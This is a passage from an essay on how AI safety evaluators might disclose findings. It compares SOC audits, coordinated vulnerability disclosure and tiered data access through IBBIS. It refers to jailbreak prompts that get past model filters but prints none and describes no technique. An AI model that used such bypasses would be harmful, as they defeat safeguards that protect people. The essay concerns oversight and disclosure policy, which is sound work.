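In a SOC 2 audit, the audited company pays for the work, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars even for a small firm, and decides who gets the detailed report. This arrangement works reasonably well for data security because customers have bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy a service until it has read the report, and its own security staff will notice if the auditor's tests were weak.

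An AI evaluator could easily copy the two-report format. For model B, the restricted report would include the table showing that the model solved everything in categories 1 to 4. The public report would give the verdict and the facts needed to interpret it. Some informed outsiders would then know about the pattern, unlike in blinded pass/fail reporting, and the evaluator would be embarrassed if its public opinion ignored it.

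Letting companies choose who reads the report is less suitable for AI safety evaluations. Customers care about their own data, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never buy it, so they have no bargaining power. A developer could give the restricted report to friendly customers and refuse an academic critic. A nondisclosure agreement also protects a working jailbreak poorly, because an attacker might sign one. The restricted report could safely contain scores and perhaps categories, but the prompts that bypassed the safeguards would need tighter control.

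SOC auditors also need a professional licence. AI evaluators have no equivalent yet and no common standard, so a short public opinion on a model would convey less than a SOC 3 report does.

Developers may soon have to settle these questions. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 the companies behind September's White House document agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Such a committee is a natural reader for a detailed report. CNA lists no deadline for telling the public what the auditor found.

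### Details after a fix or a deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately, and publish the details once the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The best-known deadline is set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives companies 90 days to release a fix. If a company does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. Otherwise, it normally publishes when the 90 days are over.

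Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each discovery within about a week of reporting it. The announcement names the company, the product and the deadline, but includes no technical details. A similar public notice would suit a private AI evaluation.

Suppose an evaluator tells model B's developer on 1 March that some prompts get past the model's filters. Under the same rules, the public would learn within a week that a problem existed, and the developer would have until 30 May to fix it. If the developer fixed it on 20 April, the evaluator would publish the details on 20 May.

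Nobody has to vet readers in this system, since the details go first to the company responsible and then to everyone. The main drawbacks are the time it takes researchers and the harm to people who haven't updated their software when the details come out. If a flaw affects many companies, someone also has to find them all. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University often does this, and its usual deadline is 45 days.

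The approach also works well for safeguard failures in models that run on the developer's own servers. Once the developer repairs a filter, every user has the repaired version, so the extra 30 days may not be necessary. But the same prompts may work on other companies' models, so an evaluator would need to tell those developers too, or publish only a general description.

A publication deadline works badly for open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally, and for capability results. A developer can't simply patch a model's knowledge of biology, and the safeguards around that knowledge may fail later. In these cases, a deadline would still be useful for making the developer explain what it has done, but the evaluator shouldn't automatically publish the dangerous details when the deadline passes.

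### A neutral body that vets readers

Some data stays dangerous even after the flaw it reveals is fixed. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of harmful proteins that often got past the software DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They told the software's makers first, and the makers had improved their products by the time the paper came out.

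The researchers still thought it too risky to publish all their data and code, but other scientists needed some of it to check the findings. They gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, which sorts it into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they can use and share the data.

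Biologists had no such system during the H5N1 dispute. Storage and reviews cost money for as long as the data is sensitive, so the authors gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for them. The arrangement also allows material to be released if it stops being dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

For AI evaluations, the most valuable feature is that neither the developer nor the evaluator chooses the readers. SecureBio vets people who request its BioTIER prompts, and probably does it well, but an evaluator that wanted to hide a weak test could refuse access to the expert most likely to notice the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier, which is for trusted networks, also needs someone independent to decide who is trusted.

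Separate tiers also limit the damage from leaks. If each approved reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 readers and 63% with 100. The host might let 100 researchers see a model's grades by case number, 20 see the categories, and only three or four read the prompts and outputs. The largest group could recalculate the scores, and the smallest could check the answer key.

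The *Science* data came from one project, and a researcher who waits two months for it loses little. The same wait would be a bigger problem for evaluation results, which arrive with every new model and may be out of date within the year. A host could approve a group of readers in advance and let them see each new set of results at once, but it would have to check from time to time whether they had changed jobs, perhaps to work for one of the developers.

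The host also needs to let approved readers disagree in public. A reader who finds that a fifth of the answer key is wrong should be able to say so without revealing any of the questions. If the access agreement requires the evaluator's permission for that, readers are in the same position as an evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish.
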